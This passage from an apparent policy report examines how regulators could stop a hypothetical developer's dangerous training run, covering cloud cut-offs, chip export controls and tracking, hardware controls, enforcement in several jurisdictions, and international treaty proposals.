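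But the provider could not tell from its records that the model had crossed a danger level, so it would not know when to act. Heim and colleagues accept that a provider cannot check whether a customer ran a particular safety test, or what data it used, without seeing the customer's code and data. A rule that automatically cut off any undeclared run at 10^26 FLOP would stop this one on about day 78, roughly 16 days after the worrying test result. The rule would not stop the run if the company had filed its notice.

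Unlike Shavit, Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognise large pre-training runs from data they already hold. The two views are compatible if the customer isn't disguising its work, since few other jobs would keep 30,000 linked chips busy for three months. A customer that did disguise its work would be harder to detect, and Heim and colleagues list evasion among the unsolved problems. A customer could also split its work among several providers, so a regulator could add up the figures only if all providers reported them in the same format.

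A company whose cloud service is cut off may have saved copies of the weights elsewhere and could resume training with another provider, so an order would have to cover stored copies and apply to the other large providers too.

### Who should decide on a cut-off

A cloud provider has a financial interest in keeping its customers. At the chip price assumed earlier, a cut-off with 31 days left would cost the hypothetical company's provider about $45 million in rent. A provider that also owns shares in the developer has a further reason to overlook violations, although one that sells a competing model has a reason to find them.

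Providers already make such decisions under their own terms of service. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud division gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending it over violent posts. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and the site was offline for about a month. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services used by an Israeli military unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. A newspaper had to alert Microsoft, much as a tester would have to alert the hypothetical company's provider.

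It would be better for a public agency to decide whether to stop a job and for the provider to carry out the decision. The agency can receive a tester's report, demand the test results and weigh the danger, and it loses no rental income if the job stops. In an emergency, the provider might be allowed to pause a job for two days on its own authority, provided that it told the agency at once and resumed service if the agency did not confirm the pause. The law would also have to protect a provider that follows an order in good faith, since it would otherwise hesitate for fear that the customer would sue.

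The customer needs written reasons, a chance to reply within days, and an appeal to a judge who can lift the order. The customer also needs the provider to preserve the saved weights, because otherwise it would have to start training over even if it won the appeal. Compensation for unfounded orders would give the agency a reason to be careful but might also make it too timid, so a legislature could limit compensation to the cost of the idle chips.

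### American rules on identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The proposal implemented part of Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked, and no final version is publicly known. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the scheme to domestic customers, and that extension would have covered the hypothetical company.

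The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, has since imposed a narrower duty through an export control rule that came into force on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies had been unable to buy the most advanced American chips lawfully since 2023, but it appeared that they could rent them in countries such as Malaysia.

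The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the sender knows will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it also covers using such chips to train models for those companies. The sender must ask about the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the sender must resolve the doubt before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that later takes on restricted customers needs its own licence. One that already served them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

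The threshold is a limit on speed, unlike the compute thresholds in the EU and California. It is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At the speed the European Commission assumes for an H100, 750 chips would take about ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than eight years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore affects customers far below the frontier, but it applies based on where they are headquartered, regardless of whether their models are dangerous.

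BIS may also have exceeded its powers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to change that, the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives has passed the bill (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026), but it has not become law. BIS now claims that the 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls its claims about past rentals contestable. A provider facing punishment for past rentals would have a reasonable defence because of BIS's earlier advice.

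### Penalties for illegal chip sales

Export controls have the longest record of punished violations of any rules about computing power. The main cases of 2025 and 2026 include penalties for selling chipmaking or chip design tools and prosecutions for smuggling chips.

| Date | Case | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Cadence, an American software company, agrees to plead guilty to selling chip design tools to a Chinese military university | More than $140 million in penalties |
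| December 2025 | Prosecutors announce guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner over Nvidia chips bound for China | At least $160 million of chips |
| February 2026 | Applied Materials settles claims that it shipped chip-making equipment to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC without licences | About $252 million in penalties |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors charge three people with diverting servers and AI technology to China | $2.5 billion of goods |

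The figure for the last case comes from Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, in a June report based largely on NBC's coverage. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that the accused include a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. The charges have not been proven.

American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal export, and Applied Materials paid about that much. This is a stronger deterrent than the fixed sums in SB 53. If a smuggler makes a 20 per cent profit on a shipment, a fine of twice its value deters the sale even when the chance of detection is one in ten. A small trading firm may have no money left by the time prosecutors find it, but individuals also face up to 20 years in prison.

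Smuggling has continued anyway. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If one developer had 140,000 H100s, it could build four clusters the size of the hypothetical company's. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. These figures are rough because smugglers hide their activity, and nobody knows how many more chips would have reached China without the controls.

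The Senate has passed a bill from Senator Rounds that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. A penalty like the one Applied Materials paid would earn a whistleblower between $25 million and $76 million. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Similar rewards could help enforce rules on training, because SB 53 offers no reward to a tester who risks a career by reporting a violation. But 30 per cent of a $1 million fine is $300,000, which would be little compensation for a well-paid engineer who took that risk.

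The export cases show that a government can impose large penalties on companies that depend on access to advanced technology, but they are weaker evidence that it could enforce a rule against risky training. A prosecutor can prove an illegal sale with invoices, shipping papers and serial numbers, and does not have to show that the buyer did anything dangerous. Most of the defendants were sellers and middlemen. The hypothetical company could buy any number of chips in California without an export licence. The cases were also slow. Cadence entered its plea in 2025, four years after its illegal sales ended.

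### Tracking exported chips

Congress may soon require manufacturers to make exported chips easier to trace. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act would make the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for exported advanced chips. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chip-making equipment. None of the three had become law when Eastland wrote.

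The tracking requirement could be mild. The version that a House committee approved 42–0 in March did not require location tracking or a means of remote shutdown, ZDNet Korea reported, and it let the commerce secretary waive parts of the rules. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out that periodic audits at the buyer's site would satisfy that version. An owner who knows the date of an audit can move the chips back for the day. Rehman's objection is sound, and Shavit's inspection scheme relies on random selection for the same reason.

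Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing. Three companies that develop tracking technology, and would profit from the bill, have also endorsed it.

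Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (specialised companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. A program on each server sends Nvidia data about the chips, and newer chips can also prove their identity cryptographically (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has disclosed no penalty for customers that refuse.

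Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from the research centre CSET that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. One common method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an unexplained round-trip delay of a third of a millisecond makes the chip's distance uncertain by roughly 20 miles. Someone trying to cheat can delay the answer but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby. An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in mainland China, but not to tell which of two neighbouring data centres holds it.

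A location check helps enforce rules on training only indirectly. It does not reveal who is using the chip or for what, but a regulator that knows where the large clusters are also knows where to send inspectors and whom to order to stop.

### Controls in chips and cloud services

Sastry and colleagues discuss four ways to use computing power for enforcement, but they disagree widely about which, if any, would be desirable.

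| Control | What triggers it | What it stops | Who could abuse it | Working version by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on linking chips | A connection outside an authorised group | Training across many chips | Whoever authorises the groups | Only a weaker form, in chips Nvidia made for China |
| Remotely renewed licences | A licence expires and the authority does not renew it | Use of the chip, or its full speed | The licensing authority, or a thief with its signing key | None publicly known for AI chips |
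| Consent of several parties | A request to start a large run | That run | Any party with a veto | None publicly known for AI training |
| Usage limits set by cloud companies | A breach of the provider's terms | The customer's job or account | The provider | Yes for accounts, but not for individual models |

American export rules have partly tested limits on linking chips. The rules of October 2022 restricted powerful chips only if they could also exchange data at high speed, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. BIS dropped the link-speed test in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula 6ND, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek's success shows that good engineers can work around moderately slow links, but not that they could work around the far stricter limit that Sastry and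 colleagues describe. That limit would also obstruct honest customers who need large clusters, unless an authority could enlarge the authorised group for them.

With remotely renewed licences, a chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid cryptographic certificate. An authority could stop a violator by not renewing the licence, even if the owner refused to cooperate. The basic idea is not new, since Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a licence. But a determined owner may remove the check. In May 2022, little more than a year after Nvidia introduced a firmware limit on cryptocurrency mining, the mining company NiceHash announced that its software bypassed the limit completely. A frontier developer would have more money and better engineers than most cryptocurrency miners, though it would also have more to lose if an inspector found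 a modified chip.

Requiring several parties to approve a run protects against one corrupt or careless official, but requiring more signatures also blocks more safe runs. Suppose that a regulator, an auditor and the compute provider each independently refuse 5 per cent of safe runs and approve 20 per cent of dangerous ones. If all three must agree, they block 14 per cent of safe runs and let through 0.8 per cent of dangerous ones. If any two are enough, they block only 0.7 per cent of safe runs but let through about 10 per cent of dangerous ones. In practice their mistakes would not be independent, because all three would probably rely on the same tests from the developer. Banks and software companies already require several people to approve the use of their most sensitive cryptographic keys, but nobody is publicly known to have built such a requirement into AI chips.

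Of the four controls, only usage limits set by cloud companies are in ordinary use. A provider can forbid a kind of work in its contract and close the accounts of customers who break the contract. Heim and colleagues note that a provider cannot currently block a particular model this way, because it would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise the model. Further research might let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the work itself. For now, a provider that wants to stop one dangerous model may have to cut off everything the customer runs.

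### Speed and the risk of a wrongful shutdown

Automatic controls are attractive because they take effect without a hearing and don't depend on the managers who ignored the test result. But remotely renewed licences illustrate why faster controls do more damage when they fail.

Suppose each chip's licence lasts 30 days and renewals are spread evenly over the month. If the authority refused to renew the hypothetical company's licences, about a third of its chips would stop within 10 days and the last after 30 days, just before the training run was due to end. The company could keep training on a shrinking cluster in the meantime. With one-day licences, all the chips would stop within a day, but if the licensing computers then failed for two days, every honest customer's chips would stop too. With 30-day licences, the same failure would stop only about 7 per cent of them, which is still 200,000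 chips in a worldwide stock of 3 million.

A grace period would protect honest customers from a technical failure, but it would give a violator the same extra days. The authority could avoid this by issuing long licences and, when it found a violation, sending the chip a separate signed order to stop. The owner could try to block that order. The chip would still stop when its licence ran out, but by then the owner might have finished a 94-day run.

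A control that can stop any chip also attracts hackers and hostile governments. Someone who stole the signing key could shut down everyone's AI systems, including those of hospitals and banks. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including the possibility of remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches and argued publicly against adding them. Such suspicion, even if unfounded, gives foreign customers a reason to buy chips from another country, which the control would not cover.

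Privacy is a smaller problem, because large training runs involve companies more than individuals. Heim and colleagues note that data protection law mostly protects natural persons and places fewer limits on information about companies. But a competitor could learn from usage records when a developer's next model was coming. Enforcement also burdens businesses that follow the rules. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

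The concentration of power is harder to limit than any of this. An official who can shut down a dangerous training run can also shut down computing at a critic's company or a foreign competitor. The safeguards Sastry and colleagues recommend include leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, reserving such controls for risks that justify acting in advance, and periodically reviewing which technologies to control. They also call for procedural protections. For a remote shutdown, these should include the same written reasons and quick appeal that a cloud customer needs, and preferably require more than one institution to sign the order.

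Installing such controls would take years. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require its mechanisms, according to the text Rehman quotes. It would apply only to chips sent abroad or moved within a foreign country, so it would not cover the 30,000 chips that the hypothetical company is running in California. To stop that run, an enforcer needs a compute provider that will cut the service or an order that the company will obey.

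## The same violation in different jurisdictions

Whether anyone can give the hypothetical company a binding order depends on where it trains and sells its model. Earlier sections tested its conduct against European and Californian law. For China, South Korea and the United Kingdom, suppose that a local company does the same thing. It publicly promises to halt training if its model reaches a danger level, learns two thirds of the way through a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP that the model has crossed that level, and continues without the promised safeguards.

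### China: approval before a public launch

China has no compute threshold, and its rules apply mainly when a service reaches the public. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI. Anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must assess its security and file details with the CAC. This covers almost any chatbot. Though officially a filing, the process works much like a licence, because officials test the model and can keep it off the market. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it.

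The company sends its provincial CAC office an account of its training data, its safeguards and its own test results. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer. Most of the risks concern the content of the answers, such as political material, discrimination and false information, so a model that could break into well-defended networks might well pass.

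The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so the hypothetical run does not seem to violate them.

The CAC can warn services that fall under the measures, criticise them publicly, order corrections and suspend them. Fines come from other laws, including the amended Cybersecurity Law, which since January 2026 has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for violations with the most serious consequences. The known penalties against AI services have mostly been small. In 2024 a local office in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website that had produced unlawful content, and made it switch off the writing function for 15 days. The first phase of a national campaign in 2025 removed more than 3,500 AI products, many of them small apps.

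The case of Didi, a ride-hailing company, is a better guide to what a large developer might face. In July 2021, days after Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app while the investigation was still under way. A year later it fined Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for breaches of data and security law, and fined two executives 1 million yuan each. If the Chinese leadership considered a training run dangerous, officials could probably stop it within days, even if the interim measures didn't cover it. But they would first have to learn of the test result, and no filing duty would require the developer to report it.

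### South Korea: a compute threshold with a tiny fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP in total (the same figure as in California), use the most advanced technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company with such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life cycle, set up a system for monitoring and responding to incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

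The ministry can demand documents, inspect the company's premises and order it to stop or correct a violation. Neglecting the safety duties carries no fine of its own, but a company that disobeys an order can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would impose no fines and would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. The hypothetical company would therefore pay nothing before January 2027, and the maximum fine after that would be one hundred-thousandth of the $2 billion it stands to gain.

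The timing of the duties is also a problem. SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it begins a run that will pass 10^26 FLOP, but the Korean threshold refers to the compute a model has already accumulated. Read literally, the Korean act would impose its duties only from about day 78 of the hypothetical run, 16 days after the test result. The act also defines a developer as a business that develops AI and provides it to others, so the company could argue that it has not yet provided this model to anyone.

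### The United Kingdom: capable testers without legal powers

The United Kingdom has no compute threshold and no statute on frontier models. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles, including safety and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not done so by late 2026.

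Existing regulators can enforce a duty to assess risk when the risk falls within their field. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, threatened to stop Snap from offering its chatbot My AI because the company might not have properly assessed the risks to users' privacy. Snap then assessed the risks more fully, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. No regulator has the same responsibility for a model's ability to hack.

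The AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, tests models for such abilities, often before release. Developers give it access voluntarily. If its staff tested the hypothetical model and agreed that it had crossed the danger level, they could warn the company and ministers, but they could not order a halt or impose a fine.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 might fill the gap. It requires employers to protect the public, as far as is reasonably practicable, from risks to health and safety that arise from their work. In a case about bacteria in the cooling system of London's Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held in 1993 that prosecutors had to prove only a risk to the public, not that anyone had breathed the bacteria in. An inspector who believes that an activity risks serious personal injury can forbid it immediately, and an appeal does not automatically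 suspend the ban. An enforcer would want almost exactly this power over a training run. However, nobody is known to have used it against one, and the inspector would need to show how a model's ability to break into networks could injure people, for example by disabling a hospital.

### The case compared

A dagger (†) marks a legal reading that no court has tested.

| Jurisdiction | Is it a violation? | Who acts | How fast | Strongest remedy | Can the run be stopped? |
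|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Unclear while the model stays in the laboratory† | European Commission | About 74 days for an ordinary order | Fine of 3% of turnover; withdrawal from the market | Only by interim measures† or by agreement |
| California | Very likely, because the company broke its framework† | State attorney general | Days for a first hearing, months for a contested order | Injunction under the Unfair Competition Law†; $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Yes, if a judge is persuaded† |
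| US federal law | Only if the broken promise deceived consumers† | Federal Trade Commission | Months or years | Order on future conduct, with fines for breaking it | Unlikely in time |
| China | Probably not before a public launch† | CAC | Days, if the leadership treats it as urgent | Suspension of services; large fines under data and security law | Probably in practice, though no AI rule provides for it† |
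| United Kingdom | Not of any AI law; perhaps of safety law† | Health and Safety Executive | The same day, once an inspector is convinced† | Immediate prohibition; unlimited fine† | Perhaps† |
| South Korea | Probably not before day 78† | Ministry of Science and ICT | No routine investigations before January 2027 | Order to stop or correct; fine of about $20,000 for disobeying | Perhaps, by such an order† |

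The violation is clearest in California, but SB 53 itself gives the state no power to stop the run. The Chinese authorities could probably stop it most easily, although their AI rules hardly apply to it. So a regulator's power over a company may matter more than how well its rules cover the conduct. That power is also less predictable, because a Chinese company has to guess what officials will treat as urgent, while a Californian company can look up which promises bind it.

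### What explains the differences

In every row of the table, a single public body decides whether to enforce the rule. If it lacks the staff or the will, a rival company or a citizen usually cannot enforce the rule instead. Technical staff and legal powers are also often in different institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute has testers but no legal powers, while the European Commission has strong powers but was still building its testing facilities in September.

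American enforcers face constitutional limits on each step, including compulsory publication. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech, because those parts probably violated the companies' freedom of speech. A developer could cite that ruling to challenge the reports SB 53 requires. The state would reply that a report on a product's danger is closer to a safety label than to a political opinion, which seems right.

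In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a city could not make hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand without first letting them object to a neutral decision-maker. The random chip inspections Shavit proposed would meet the same objection unless courts treated AI as a closely regulated industry, like mining or the sale of firearms. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) expect companies to resist monitoring through their chips even if it reveals no private data. They cite the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple unlock a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before the court ruled, so the case did not settle whether a company has to comply with such a demand. They add that large AI laboratories have been fairly willing to work with the government on safety, which could make monitoring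 easier than privacy advocates expect.

A president who wanted to halt a run by decree would face a third limit. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. European and American companies also have procedural rights in the EU, but these mostly regulate how the Commission acts. In competition cases, for example, a company must provide facts and documents but need not admit to an infringement. A Chinese company can challenge an official decision in court, but the courts answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to obstruct an order that its leaders support.

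A regulator's power over a foreign firm depends largely on what the firm would lose by leaving the market. The AI Act binds any provider whose models reach users in the EU. Nagrath (2026) objects to this on behalf of American firms in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*. South Korea's act also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and it requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. The CAC can have a foreign service blocked. These measures work against a company that wants access to the market. But Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, rejected the jurisdiction of the Dutch data protection authority, which fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had also not changed its conduct after earlier European fines, so the authority considered holding its directors personally liable.

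Enforcement can also cost a government money. According to the Los Angeles Times, California attracted $366 billion of venture capital for AI in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued OpenAI, but an order to test models more safely threatens that income much less than an order to stop training would.

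### Washington against the states

Since 2025 the federal government has tried to override the state laws that would catch the hypothetical company. Congress refused first. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. President Trump then turned to his own powers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out the main steps:

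- In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement, under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

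Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. He is probably right about the order, which instructs federal officials and has no direct effect on state statutes. An agency's binding rules can sometimes displace state law if Congress has given it the authority, but a policy statement is not a binding rule. In practice, the administration has to rely on lawsuits, funding and persuasion.

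These have had some effect on smaller states. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May, before any court had ruled on the suits xAI and the Justice Department had brought over the act. Colorado had already delayed the act once, so the suits were probably not the only reason. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, that resembled SB 53 and used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia told a panel on 1 December that he would bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

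Only Congress can settle the matter quickly. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. As introduced in July, it would stop states from imposing new duties on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would remove most of SB 53. But the bill preserves generally applicable state laws, so California could still sue over unfair competition or public nuisance, as it did in November. The hypothetical company would be much better off, because the state's best claim against it is that it violated its framework.

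On 19 November one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline of a different version, in which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. Industry wants a single standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, told the same panel that inconsistent duties burden smaller businesses most. That objection is weaker against rules that apply only above 10^26 operations, since no small business trains such models. The harder problem is deciding which law is more protective. California requires companies to follow their frameworks, and Illinois will require audits. If the federal law had stricter audit requirements but a weaker duty to follow frameworks, a court would have to compare the federal and state laws clause by clause.

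Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will control the new Congress from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may proceed without her Republican co-sponsor, and that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a federal minimum, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that overrides the states, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory has led to a court ruling against a state AI law, and SB 53 remains in force.

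### American pressure on European enforcement

The EU does not need American consent to enforce the AI Act, but the United States can retaliate if it does. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under its competition rules for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reports. In October the American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, warned in a Financial Times interview of "devastating" retaliation if Brussels restricted American technology companies, according to a Romanian report of the interview, cursdeguvernare.ro's *Ambasadorul SUA avertizează UE cu privire la ”represalii devastatoare*. The United States had already barred five Europeans from entering the country in December 2025: Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the EU's digital rules, and four people from organisations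 that work against disinformation and online hate.

The Commission might hesitate because the trade at stake is worth far more than the fine. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariff would come to more than €5 billion a year, roughly ten times the largest fine the Commission could impose on the hypothetical company. American importers would pay the tariff initially, but European exporters would lose sales. In November the US trade representative proposed a 15 per cent tariff on European goods. The stated reason was excess industrial capacity, and the Ukrainian news site For-UA, citing Politico, mentions no connection with AI rules. Still, trade officials negotiating over that tariff have a reason to dislike a new dispute.

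Nagrath argues that the AI Act's compliance costs and fines could deter American investment and help China catch up. The costs do fall mainly on American firms, because they supply most of the models. But the Act also applies to Chinese providers, some of which received the AI Office's requests in August. And the duty to reduce risk requires little of a careful developer beyond what it has already promised to do.

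The evidence does not show that the threats have stopped enforcement. The Commission fined Google despite earlier threats, and its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic continued after the ambassador's interview. The inquiry's slow start could equally reflect a lack of staff or doubts about the law. Lawyers were contesting the Act's reach when the inquiry became public, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The formal proceedings that Bloomberg expects in December or January will be a better test. But if the Commission opens them and then settles for minor changes, it will be hard to tell whether it did so because of the evidence or the tariffs.

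*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers ask EU leaders to use every enforcement measure, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to verify what developers declare about their compute and test results. European leaders hope that the American elections have made a global agreement on AI more likely. Trump's loss of Congress might help, but it will not necessarily remove the threat of US tariffs, because presidents have imposed many tariffs without a new vote in Congress.

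### When the violator is another state

A government may also protect a developer that breaks the rules, or be the developer itself. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and South Korea's act has a similar exemption. A defence ministry in the EU or South Korea could therefore carry out the hypothetical run without breaking either act.

Another country could complain, but no court could compel the government to stop. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its authority, and it relies on the UN Security Council to enforce its judgments. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States then used its veto, which China also has, to block a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

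Some proposals would create an international authority to enforce compute rules, while others would do without one. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a global ban on training AI above an agreed amount of compute, but they left the enforcement agency to later negotiations. The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Member countries would refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or to buy goods made with those countries' AI.

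The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the compute provider would check the notice before granting access to the chips. The board considers this technically feasible but warns that developers could evade some hardware checks by renting chips in another jurisdiction, so the scheme would fail if one country with large data centres stayed out.

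The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability, published a much stricter draft in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above 10^24 FLOP and monitors training above 10^22 FLOP. Members would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At the speed the European Commission assumes, 16 H100s would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could not quickly break the ban with a cluster small enough to go unregistered. The hypothetical company's 30,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than 19 hours.

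Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states will restrain one another without a treaty. They say any state that sees a rival nearing dominance through AI can sabotage the rival's project, and that fear of sabotage deters every state.

| Proposal | Who judges a violation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | An agency still to be negotiated | Left open |
| Trager and colleagues | An international organisation, which certifies each country | Loss of chips and of export markets |
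| Scheme described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board | A government or international body, with compute providers checking notices | Loss of access to computing power |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | A technical body inspects, and a council of leading members decides | Inspection, sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or force |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Each state, from its own intelligence | Sabotage, cyberattack or an attack on data centres |

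Force is allowed in both of the last two rows, but the risk of error differs. A rival's intelligence agency sees a large cluster and a high electricity bill, which look the same whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An inspector could ask for the records before anyone attacked, but a treaty could reduce the danger of war only if its members waited for that inspection.

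### What nuclear safeguards suggest

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for such inspections. Its inspectors check that countries have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aim to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. If the agency's board of 35 countries finds a violation, it reports the country to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

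Nuclear inspections have a mixed record. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, largely because they visited only the sites that Iraq had declared. Their powers were expanded as a result. In 1992 they found that North Korea's declaration of plutonium did not match their samples, and the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993. Despite diplomacy and pressure, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, thirteen years after the referral.

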